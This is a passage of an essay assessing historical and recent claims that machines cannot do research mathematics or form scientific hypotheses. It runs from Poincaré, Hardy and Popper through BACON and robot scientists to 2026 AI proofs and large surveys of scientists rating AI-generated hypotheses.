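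Poincaré also thought that mathematicians feel the rules for choosing and can hardly state them. He asked how anyone could imagine a sieve "capable of applying them mechanically". Polanyi made a similar point about tacit knowledge half a century later, and AlphaGo's skill at choosing moves is an answer to both. Poincaré's picture of invention, in which one process produces many candidates and another picks out the good ones, also suits a computer rather well.

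In *Mathematical Proof* (1929), the English number theorist G. H. Hardy considered a finite set of rules that would determine whether any given formula was provable. He was sure that no such rules existed, and thought this fortunate because they would have put mathematicians out of work. He wrote that only a "very unsophisticated outsider" imagines that mathematicians make discoveries by turning the handle of "some miraculous machine".

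Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that, as Hardy had said, no mechanical rules can settle every formula. But a machine does not need to settle every formula to be a good mathematician, any more than a person does. A program that checks all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. If the statement has no proof, the search may never end, so the program does not provide the rules Hardy had in mind. For an interesting theorem, the search would also take far too long to be practical. The practical question is therefore whether a machine can choose well enough to find proofs in a reasonable time, which is closer to Poincaré's question than to Hardy's.

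In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), the physicist Roger Penrose made the most ambitious argument for this claim. It rests on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms and mechanical rules strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules proved it, they would contradict themselves, so they cannot prove it, and it is therefore true. A mathematician who follows this reasoning has apparently seen a truth that the rules cannot prove. Penrose concluded that mathematical insight is not a computation and that no computer could fully reproduce it.

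The philosopher Hilary Putnam had given the standard reply in 1960, to an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and a machine that follows the rules can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows this about rules complicated enough to describe a mathematician's own thinking. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so the rules that describe their thinking might be inconsistent.

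Even if Penrose were right, his argument would apply to little of what mathematicians do. They seldom work on statements like Gödel's. They mostly look for proofs from the usual axioms, and a mechanical search could in principle find any such proof.

### FrontierMath and the Olympiad odds

Later doubters named particular problems, which made their claims easier to test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems with answers, often large numbers, that a program can check. The best models solved fewer than 2 percent. Three winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics, looked at some of the harder problems. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging" and expected them to resist AI for several years at least. Timothy Gowers thought that getting even one right was well beyond the models of the day. Richard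 Borcherds cautioned that answering such questions is not quite the same as producing original proofs.

A month later OpenAI announced a score of about 25 percent for its model o3. That was still consistent with Tao's prediction, since roughly a quarter of the problems were at the level of undergraduate courses or student competitions. But in December 2025 OpenAI reported about 40 percent for GPT-5.2, so at least 15 percentage points must have come from harder problems, and Tao's "several years" was too long for those.

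Borcherds's caution was the more useful remark, because none of these scores showed whether a model could prove anything new. FrontierMath has since added a separate set of problems that nobody had solved. According to an August 2026 comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, models had solved 3 of the 50, mostly less interesting ones.

The other forecast concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which high school students have two days to write proofs for six problems. In 2021 two writers on AI risk, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, estimated the chance that an AI system would reach the gold medal standard by 2025. Christiano said 8 percent and Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that a system would solve the hardest problem of any Olympiad in that period.

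Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that several models solved five of the six problems in July 2025. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 points out of 42, the cutoff for gold. They failed on the sixth problem, the hardest by Christiano's definition, so the event he had given a 4 percent chance did not happen.

Both forecasts gave gold some chance, so neither counts as overturned under the scoring rule. But Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability Christiano did, so someone who had trusted them equally should afterwards have favored Yudkowsky by two to one. One event justifies only this modest shift, since things with an 8 percent chance, as Christiano gave gold, happen about one time in twelve.

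Quanta Magazine reported that the medals shocked mathematicians, but Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, and success at them would not necessarily carry over to research. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that Olympiad gold was still "a pretty good baseline" for what models could solve, though that soon stopped being true.

### From the unit distance conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis

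In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points in a row can give 99 such pairs, and a ten-by-ten grid gives 180. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős showed that suitably scaled grids do better, with a count that grows slightly faster than the number of points. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is large enough. The model showed that some arrangements break this limit.

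Many mathematicians considered the model's proof the most significant AI result up to then, The Decoder reports. Within a week, human researchers had understood its main technique and adapted it to disprove another major conjecture.

In July, a counterexample that Anthropic's model Fable helped to find disproved the Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, in three or more dimensions. The conjecture was about rules for moving points that use only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It was that if such a rule multiplies all small areas or volumes by the same nonzero factor, another such rule can undo it. For example, the rule that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) leaves the area of every small region unchanged, and the rule that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it.

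Anyone can check the counterexample by calculating the factor and finding two points that the rule sends to the same place, which means no second rule could reverse it. In a post that month, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. Some method had to narrow the candidates, much as Poincaré's sieve was supposed to.

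In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the model proved that they can break down. This case is weaker evidence of what a machine can do unaided. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumors among mathematicians about the proof's origins, though OpenAI denied all the allegations.

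On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) review the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counts 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Forty-two percent have a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

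The failures matter for judging how capable the model is. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, and the model made some progress on roughly 9 percent of them. An average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated cost $100 to $1,000. No mathematician in history has solved one in eleven famous problems in an afternoon each, but the model was still likely to fail on any given problem.

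Companies choose what to announce, so independent tests are a useful check. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes one called First Proof, in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online. Four AI systems, using models publicly available in May 2026, tried the second batch of ten problems, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the ten, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. These problems were probably easier than famous open ones, because someone had already solved them.

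The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A good formula exists for estimating how many primes lie below a number *x*, and its error depends on where the zeta function equals zero. Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. If so, the error is never much larger than the square root of *x*.

One of the October papers had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. It rules out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they might have been, which limits the error in estimating the number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*<sup>7/8</sup>. There are about 18 sextillion primes below 10<sup>24</sup>. Ignoring smaller factors, the October result gives that number to within about 5 percent, and the Riemann hypothesis would give it to within one part in 18 billion.

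On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how other mathematicians checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

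Two of the proof checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false argument, assuming set theory is sound. The assumption is needed because, by Gödel's theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency. Human mathematicians rely on the same assumption, so the theorem gives them no advantage over the machine here.

Claude's share of the proof is harder to determine. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). One of the first reports, collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), contrasts his months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Although the Riemann proof is the greater achievement, the October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do with little help.

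Three months earlier, Claude had tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but it raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That assessment was reasonable in August but would have been a poor basis for a forecast.

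The bare claim that machines cannot do research mathematics is overturned. The more specific statements come out as follows.

| Statement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Poincaré, 1908: it is hard to imagine a mechanical sieve for good ideas | Too vague to score |
| Hardy, 1929: no finite set of rules can tell which formulas are provable | Standing, and proved in 1936 |
| Penrose, 1989: no computer can fully reproduce mathematical insight | Too vague to score |
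| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021: 8 percent and at least 16 percent for Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened, so Yudkowsky was closer |
| Tao, 2024: FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years at least | Overturned in part |

### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

The summer's results suggested a fallback position, that AI is good mainly at finding counterexamples. The unit distance and Jacobian results were both disproofs. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more from the last days of July, of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture. The idea has some logic, because a machine can try many possible counterexamples, which are often short and easy to check, while a proof of a general statement has to cover every case.

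djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested the idea in December. The analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The record for a single year had been four.

Ranking problems by mentions avoids letting AI companies pick them, but it is only a rough guide to importance. It favors problems with a well-known name in a crowded field, and papers mention some conjectures mostly because they assume them to be true, as many number theory papers did with the Riemann hypothesis. The wave also includes problems that people solved with heavy help from AI, so its results reflect what people and machines now achieve together as well as what machines achieve alone.

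Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results that people had achieved without AI over the past decade. If machines were good mainly at counterexamples, the AI share should have been well above the human one. The difference is too small to show that machines are worse at finding them, since among 60 results it amounts to three problems.

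Leech and colleagues find nearly the same share of counterexamples in OpenAI's October release, 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent. The two counts overlap because the release was a large part of the autumn's wave, so they don't independently confirm each other. But OpenAI's list of problems and djbinder's ranking were put together in different ways, and the most famous item on either, the Riemann hypothesis, turned out to be true and needed a general proof. The fallback may have been a fair summary of results in July, but it was wrong by November.

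### What mathematicians now say is theirs

Participants at a Stanford symposium in May 2026 roughly agreed on which mathematical skills were still left to people. The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* lists defining the right concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding which questions matter. Not everyone expects even these to remain human. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Understanding AI's report from the field's main congress that July, quotes one person's prediction that AI would "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

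The 2026 results provide almost no evidence about whether machines can choose questions, because people had posed all of these problems. When Hassabis asked whether a machine could match the Riemann hypothesis, he meant coming up with the conjecture, and the proof is not evidence of that ability. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) gives an example of an even earlier step. In 1936 Turing noticed that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could be studied mathematically, and computer science grew out of that idea. No model is known to have done anything comparable. But OpenAI asked its model for solutions, so the lack of good new questions in the October release is only weak evidence that the model could not produce any.

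Some mathematicians think that the real work of mathematics is building theories, and that theorems are almost a by-product. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls his own second-best theorem "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. If he is correct, counting solved problems leaves out much of what mathematicians contribute.

The evidence on theory building is mixed. One October paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for much of her career. In messages her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she writes that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a "crazy recursive construction". So the model came up with a new mathematical object, though Moshkovitz suspects that there is a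 proof with a more natural one.

The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis seems less inventive, since its stated main contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer had a third kind of reaction, published in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). He found a favorite trick of his, replacing one kind of geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, in the model's "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick combines ideas from distant fields, which Poincaré thought was the most fruitful kind of combination.

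Each of these inventions addressed a problem that somebody had already set. A theory also provides concepts that other people use for problems its inventor never considered. It will take years to find out whether anyone uses the new code this way, so the claim that machines cannot build theories has not yet been refuted.

Tao described another human advantage on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025. He said mathematicians have a metaphorical sense of smell that warns them an approach is going wrong before they can explain why, and that it was unclear how to give it to AI. He added that game-playing programs had developed a similar sense for board positions.

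The October results suggest that models now have something similar for proofs. The standard method used too little computing for thousands of agents to try everything in parallel, so the model must have abandoned most bad approaches early or never started on them. Outsiders cannot check how it did so, because OpenAI published a summary of the attempts for only ten of the results. With the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge had months to steer Claude away from dead ends, so some of the judgment about which approaches to pursue may have been his.

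The best case for a lasting human role concerns what happens after someone finds a proof. In his essay Tao divides problem solving into five stages. Someone generates a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly, other mathematicians digest and accept it, and it enters the textbooks in its most natural form. He calls this last stage the most valuable and the "least amenable to optimization by AI tools". Part of his reason is that acceptance comes from a community, so no author, human or machine, can complete it alone.

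Tao also finds that current models explain proofs badly, dwelling on trivialities and hurrying through the new ideas. He worries, too, that a model that polishes everything evenly removes the traces human authors tend to leave when they struggle with a step, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma. Readers use these traces to see where to slow down.

Some of the 2026 results, but not all, support him on the first fault. Specialists needed only a week to reuse the unit distance proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had unpacked October's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis within two weeks. Moshkovitz, however, called the Unique Games paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without help from AI. The written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he released only the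 code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said afterwards, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. By that definition, Alpöge's 17 million lines are not yet a proof. Tao proposes a milder rule, that nobody should publish a result they can't explain in a clear, expert-level talk. Both claims are normative, but a better model could satisfy them by writing something that people understand. The partial result that experts unpacked in October probably already counts as a proof by De Toffoli and Duede's standard.

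OpenAI has begun to treat explanation as a separate job. On 26 October it released three more results, one of which disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to work out what the results mean. It also took their advice on how to release each result.

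This is decent evidence that the company's best model could not yet explain the proofs well enough by itself. But OpenAI also had reason to look cooperative. Aaronson writes that a group called the Association for Human Mathematics had condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." And models can already do part of the shepherds' job. When Moshkovitz could not find a clear statement of one step in the Unique Games paper, she asked OpenAI's model Astra for it, and Astra pieced it together from claims scattered through the text. A later model may explain such proofs well without shepherds, but mathematicians would still have to read the explanation before the field had digested the result in Tao's sense.

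## The claim that machines could not form hypotheses

Scientists have to test their hypotheses by experiment, and even a long run of successes never quite proves a hypothesis in the way that a mathematical conjecture may be proved. Twentieth-century philosophers wrote a great deal about this testing, but many of them thought that nobody could give rules for thinking of a hypothesis in the first place.

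### Popper and Hempel

This view is older than computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, William Whewell wrote in 1840 that every discovery starts with a "happy thought" whose origin we cannot trace. Francis Bacon had been more hopeful two centuries earlier, when he described a procedure for collecting facts in tables and sifting them, and expected it to produce secure knowledge.

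Karl Popper sided with Whewell. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) wrote that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas" and that every discovery contains "an irrational element". He offered this as his view "for what it is worth", because his theory concerned only how scientists test ideas once they have them. He was not writing about machines, and his words do not rule out an inventive one, since a program that guessed at random and tested each guess might find a good idea without a logical method of having ideas.

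Hempel came closer to a claim about machines in *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of a 1966 textbook, where he argued that no general rules exist for deriving hypotheses mechanically from data. His main example was childbed fever, which in 1844 killed 260 of 3,157 mothers in one division of the Vienna General Hospital. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician there, worked out the cause only after a colleague was cut during an autopsy and died of a similar illness. He guessed that doctors' hands were carrying matter from corpses to the mothers, an idea nobody could have calculated from the death figures.

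Hempel allowed an exception for simple cases. If someone measures the length of a copper rod at several temperatures, a curve-fitting rule can turn the measurements into a hypothesis about how length depends on temperature. But most theories use concepts, such as atoms, that do not appear in the data, and he did not think a mechanical rule could supply them.

### Simon's reply

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, replied to Popper in a 1973 paper. He argued that a method of discovery has to find patterns with less searching than blind trial and error, but does not have to guarantee success. In the series A B M C D M E F M, for example, someone who looks for repeated letters and letters in alphabetical order soon sees that every third letter is M and the rest run in order. Trying every conceivable rule in turn may take far longer. Whether the series will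 continue in the same way is a separate question, which Simon left to testing.

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, applied the same idea to science. The crudest method generates candidates and tests each one. Heuristic search does better by using rules of thumb to modify candidates it has already tried. Simon and colleagues called these methods "weak" because they need little knowledge of the subject. Experts have stronger methods in familiar areas, but nobody is an expert in a truly new one, so Simon and colleagues thought revolutionary science should look much like a beginner's trial and error. They conceded that the goals of such science are often vague, and asked what Darwin could have been looking for beyond some way of putting his data in order.

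### BACON and Kepler's third law

Simon's group built programs to test the idea. BACON, named after Francis Bacon, looks for laws in tables of numbers. In *A.I., Scientific Discovery and Realism*, Alai lists the main rules of the first version. If a quantity is the same in every row, BACON treats it as a constant. If two quantities rise together, it computes their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it computes their product.

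Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, to its orbital period, *P*. *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data* (Miller and Banerjee, 2025) illustrates the search for this law with three made-up planets.

| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

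Distance and period rise together, so the program divides one by the other. *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies those two and gets *D*²/*P*. This rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies them too. The product, *D*³/*P*², is 1 for every planet, which is Kepler's law. There are 24 ways to combine *D* and *P* using whole-number powers from −3 to 3, not counting reciprocals, and these rules reach the right one on the third try.

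However, people had already done much of the work by choosing the data. The program received two columns of numbers, both relevant, and did not have to work out whether a planet's brightness or color mattered. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, say that users of a later version supply the variables and also suggest which forms of law to consider. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received data equivalent to Kepler's without knowing what the numbers measured. Four found his law and a fifth came very close. Their methods resembled BACON's, which supports Simon's account of the search. But Kepler had worked on the observations for seventeen years. More than a quarter of the participants found the law when given the right two columns, which suggests that much of his achievement came before he had them.

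Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, gives a more damaging example. The law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water, relates the sines of two angles, and Simon's group gave BACON the sines. Scientists of Kepler's time had tables of the angles, which went back to Ptolemy. Ptolemy's figures for light entering water begin 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees, with each step half a degree smaller than the last. This pattern is too neat for real measurements, so somebody had probably adjusted the figures to fit it. A program looking for regularities in the historical table could have found a false law that fitted perfectly. Kepler noticed the same regularity in a later version of the table and concluded that its author had tampered with the results. BACON had no way to decide which results to trust, which is part of research taste.

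Heeffer also suspects that BACON's makers set up its rules to find Kepler's law, since the formula *P* = (11*D*² + 85*D* − 36)/60 fits the three planets equally well. This objection is weaker, because some formula of that kind fits almost any three points, and a fourth planet would distinguish the two. At a distance of 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and Heeffer's formula gives 69. But the suspicion has some basis, because Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) write in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that they used data for Kepler's law to debug BACON's early versions.

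A fairer test is a law that BACON's developers did not have in mind when they began. Around 1760 the chemist Joseph Black explained what temperature results from mixing a hot liquid with a cold one. Equal amounts of hot and cold water end up halfway between the two starting temperatures, but equal amounts of mercury and water do not. BACON gave each liquid a number of its own, so that the final temperature became a weighted average. Black called that number specific heat. It does not appear in the data, so it looks like the kind of new concept that Hempel thought no mechanical rule could supply. Alai doubts that it is, because properties of this kind summarize a regularity without explaining it, like the "virtus dormitiva", or sleep-inducing power, that supposedly explains why opium makes people sleep.

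Alai also repeats the most serious criticism, which is that Simon's programs rediscovered famous laws but never found a new one.

### Swanson and Adam

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, formed a new medical hypothesis by a nearly mechanical method. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and its platelets less likely to clump. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have thick blood and sticky platelets. The two sets of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's. In 1989 a small trial found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

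Swanson did the reasoning himself, with the help of database searches. But his method is simple enough to program, and he later worked on software that carried out much of it. The software pairs a substance that affects some bodily process with a disease that involves the same process, where the two appear in papers that do not cite each other. This produces far more pairs than anyone could test, so a person has to pick out the promising ones.

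The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, went further. Adam studied baker's yeast using a computer model of its chemistry. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain reactions but not which genes made the enzymes responsible. Adam looked up genes that make the same enzymes in other species, searched for similar genes in yeast, and proposed that these did the same job. It then designed experiments comparing normal yeast with strains lacking the gene, ran them with its own laboratory equipment, and analyzed how well each strain grew. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found support for 12 that were new. King's team confirmed some of the conclusions by hand.

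Adam had formed new, testable hypotheses, and several were right. All of them had the same form, that a certain gene makes a certain enzyme, and people had chosen that form. They were also modest, and King's team did not claim otherwise. But by 2009, the claim that machines could not form scientific hypotheses at all was false.

### Patel's question and Wolf's essay

Language models have been trained on far more papers than Swanson read. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why models that had memorized so much of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Patel thought even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that a treatment for one condition might work for another with the same symptom.

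This was a good question about the models of the day, not a forecast. Part of the answer may be that people mostly used those models to answer questions. Noticing a connection like Swanson's requires a long search through possible pairs and a way to rule out the thousands that look plausible but are false, and a chatbot that replies in a few seconds does neither.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, offered a different explanation in a March 2025 essay. Wolf had been an excellent student and was disappointed to find that this did not make him an original researcher. He argued that AI companies were making the same mistake by training and testing models on questions with known answers, which would produce obedient students, or "yes-men on servers". He thought a machine Einstein would have to ask questions nobody else had thought of and doubt assumptions in its training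 data.

Patel asked for a new connection between known facts, while Wolf wanted a challenge to the facts themselves. A machine that did what Patel asked would not have shown that it could do what Wolf wanted.

### Co-Scientist, Robin and a formula from physics

Google announced its AI co-scientist a few weeks before Wolf's essay. A user describes a research goal, and copies of Google's Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticize them and compare them in pairs. The system then revises the winners and repeats the comparison. This is close to Simon's heuristic search, except that a language model supplies both the candidates and the rules of thumb.

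The best-known test came from José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria by hijacking viruses. They wanted to know how the same pieces had reached so many species. After years of work, they had found that the DNA can pick up tails from different viruses, and a virus's tail determines which bacteria it can enter. They had not yet published this when they asked Co-Scientist the same question. Two days later, the explanation they had found was its top-ranked hypothesis. This result partly overturned Hassabis's statement, in his Nobel interview, that the right hypothesis had to come from a human scientist.

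It is debatable how much of the hypothesis was new. Penadés's group had published a large clue in 2023, when it reported that these pieces of DNA take virus tails. Penadés accepted that the parts of the hypothesis had already been published, but credited the system with putting them together. Putting such parts together is roughly what Patel had asked for, although the laboratory already knew the answer.

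Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver scarring. The system suggested three types of drug, two of which reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue. The two drugs Peltz picked himself did not. Here nobody knew the results in advance, but a critic objected that scientists had already linked the successful drugs to reduced scarring. Five types of drug are also too few to compare a person with a machine.

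In May 2025 the research organization FutureHouse presented Robin, a system that develops hypotheses over several rounds of experiments. Robin read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss, and proposed that a drug might help if it made certain cells at the back of the eye better at clearing away debris. It suggested drugs to try, people tested them on cells, and Robin analyzed the results and suggested more. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Scientists had studied related drugs in the same kind of cell before, so less of the finding was new than the announcement suggested. The tests were on cells in a dish, so they don't show that ripasudil would work in patients.

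A case from theoretical physics in February 2026 has a firmer outcome, because the hypothesis was a formula that could be proved. Physicists working with OpenAI had calculated by hand how strongly particles called gluons interact, for groups of up to six. The expressions became more complicated with each added gluon. GPT-5.2 simplified them, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then found a proof in about 12 hours, and the physicists checked it. The formula was new, unlike the laws BACON found, but people had again chosen the quantity to study and supplied the first results.

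None of these cases refutes Wolf's claim. In each, people posed the question and the machine proposed an answer that fitted what researchers already believed. The gluon result did contradict many physicists' assumption that such interactions do not occur, but the physicists who used the model had begun to doubt that assumption before they brought it in.

### How scientists rate machines' ideas

Successes like these come from hypotheses that someone chose to publicize. Surveys show what an ordinary machine hypothesis is like. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Evans, gives more detail on the largest of these surveys, which he drew on for his statement about null hypotheses.

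The researchers used a model to extract the central puzzle, the background and the authors' hypotheses from each of the 121,640 preprints. They discarded every puzzle and background containing a sentence too close to the authors' hypotheses, then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses for the remaining puzzles. Each author who took part received five of the machine hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

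The models differed most clearly from people in how rarely they proposed null hypotheses. Human authors proposed that an expected effect was absent in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so much less often. Giving the models more of the paper or access to the web did not close the gap. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the human authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

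In the remaining 9.4 percent, at least one model offered a null hypothesis without being asked. Evans's claim that "no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses" is therefore too strong. The study supports the weaker claim that models do so far less often than people.

The shortage of null hypotheses more likely comes from the scientific literature than from the obedience Wolf describes. Researchers often don't publish failed experiments, so models are trained mostly on reports of effects that exist. Training on human feedback can teach a model to give answers people like, but Bao and colleagues also tested models without this training, and those did not consistently propose more null hypotheses.

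The study found that models that answer immediately tended to produce similar hypotheses for the same paper, but it found no significant difference in diversity between reasoning models' hypotheses and those of human authors.

Despite their number, the ratings are limited evidence of quality. The scientists did not rate any human hypotheses for comparison, and they knew that a machine had written the ones they saw. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, and gave a hypothesis's probability more than twice as much weight as its novelty. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue machine hypotheses, even when both groups rated them equally highly. Many of the raters would have been reluctant to pursue a bold idea from a machine, and perhaps one from a person too.

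Machines were poor at judging the same ideas. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' by more than 0.35 on any measure, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. Models also rated machine hypotheses as more novel than the authors' when comparing the two, with one model giving the machine hypotheses an average of 6.67, against 4.36 for the authors'. This is a problem for systems such as Co-Scientist, which rely on a model to choose which hypotheses to keep.

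But a model could learn some of the scientists' taste. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small one on the ratings, then gave it pairs of biology hypotheses it had not seen. In 69 percent of the pairs, it picked the hypothesis that the scientist considered more novel, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. For comparison, independent reviewers of conference papers agree about which of two papers is better 61 percent of the time. The comparison is loose, because the reviewers were judging whole papers in other fields.

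In a smaller study, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 researchers rated AI-suggested ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average was 2.4 and the most common rating was 1, but about a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5. If reading an idea takes a minute, a research leader could find about fifteen interesting ones in an hour, which may be useful even if most of the ideas are dull.

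### What happened when people carried out the ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared written research ideas from AI and humans, without testing whether the ideas worked. More than 100 language processing researchers took part, some writing ideas and others reviewing them without knowing their source. On a ten-point scale, reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.6 for novelty and the human ideas 4.8. The AI ideas scored 0.3 points lower on feasibility, a difference that could be due to chance, and the overall scores were about the same.

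In a follow-up published in 2025, the same group assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers, one each. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas' apparent lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures.

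Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine how the experiment will go. Once they had results, they could see that some ideas did not work or were less original than they had sounded. This is good evidence that reviewers overrate machine ideas that have not been tested. It is weaker evidence that human ideas are better, because the final differences were small and 43 projects are too few to measure them precisely. The machine ideas also came from a 2024 model, in a single field where experiments run on computers.

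### The strong claim and the graded one

The claim that machines cannot form hypotheses has proved false. The weaker claim, that their hypotheses are worse or narrower than people's, has to be assessed separately for each model and kind of hypothesis.

| Statement | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Popper, 1934: there is no logical method of having new ideas | Too vague to score as a claim about machines |
| Hempel, 1966: no general mechanical rules lead from data to hypotheses and theories | Overturned in part |
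| The bare claim: machines cannot form a new, testable hypothesis | Overturned by 2009 |
| Wolf, 2025: current methods produce obedient students, not revolutionaries | Too vague to score |
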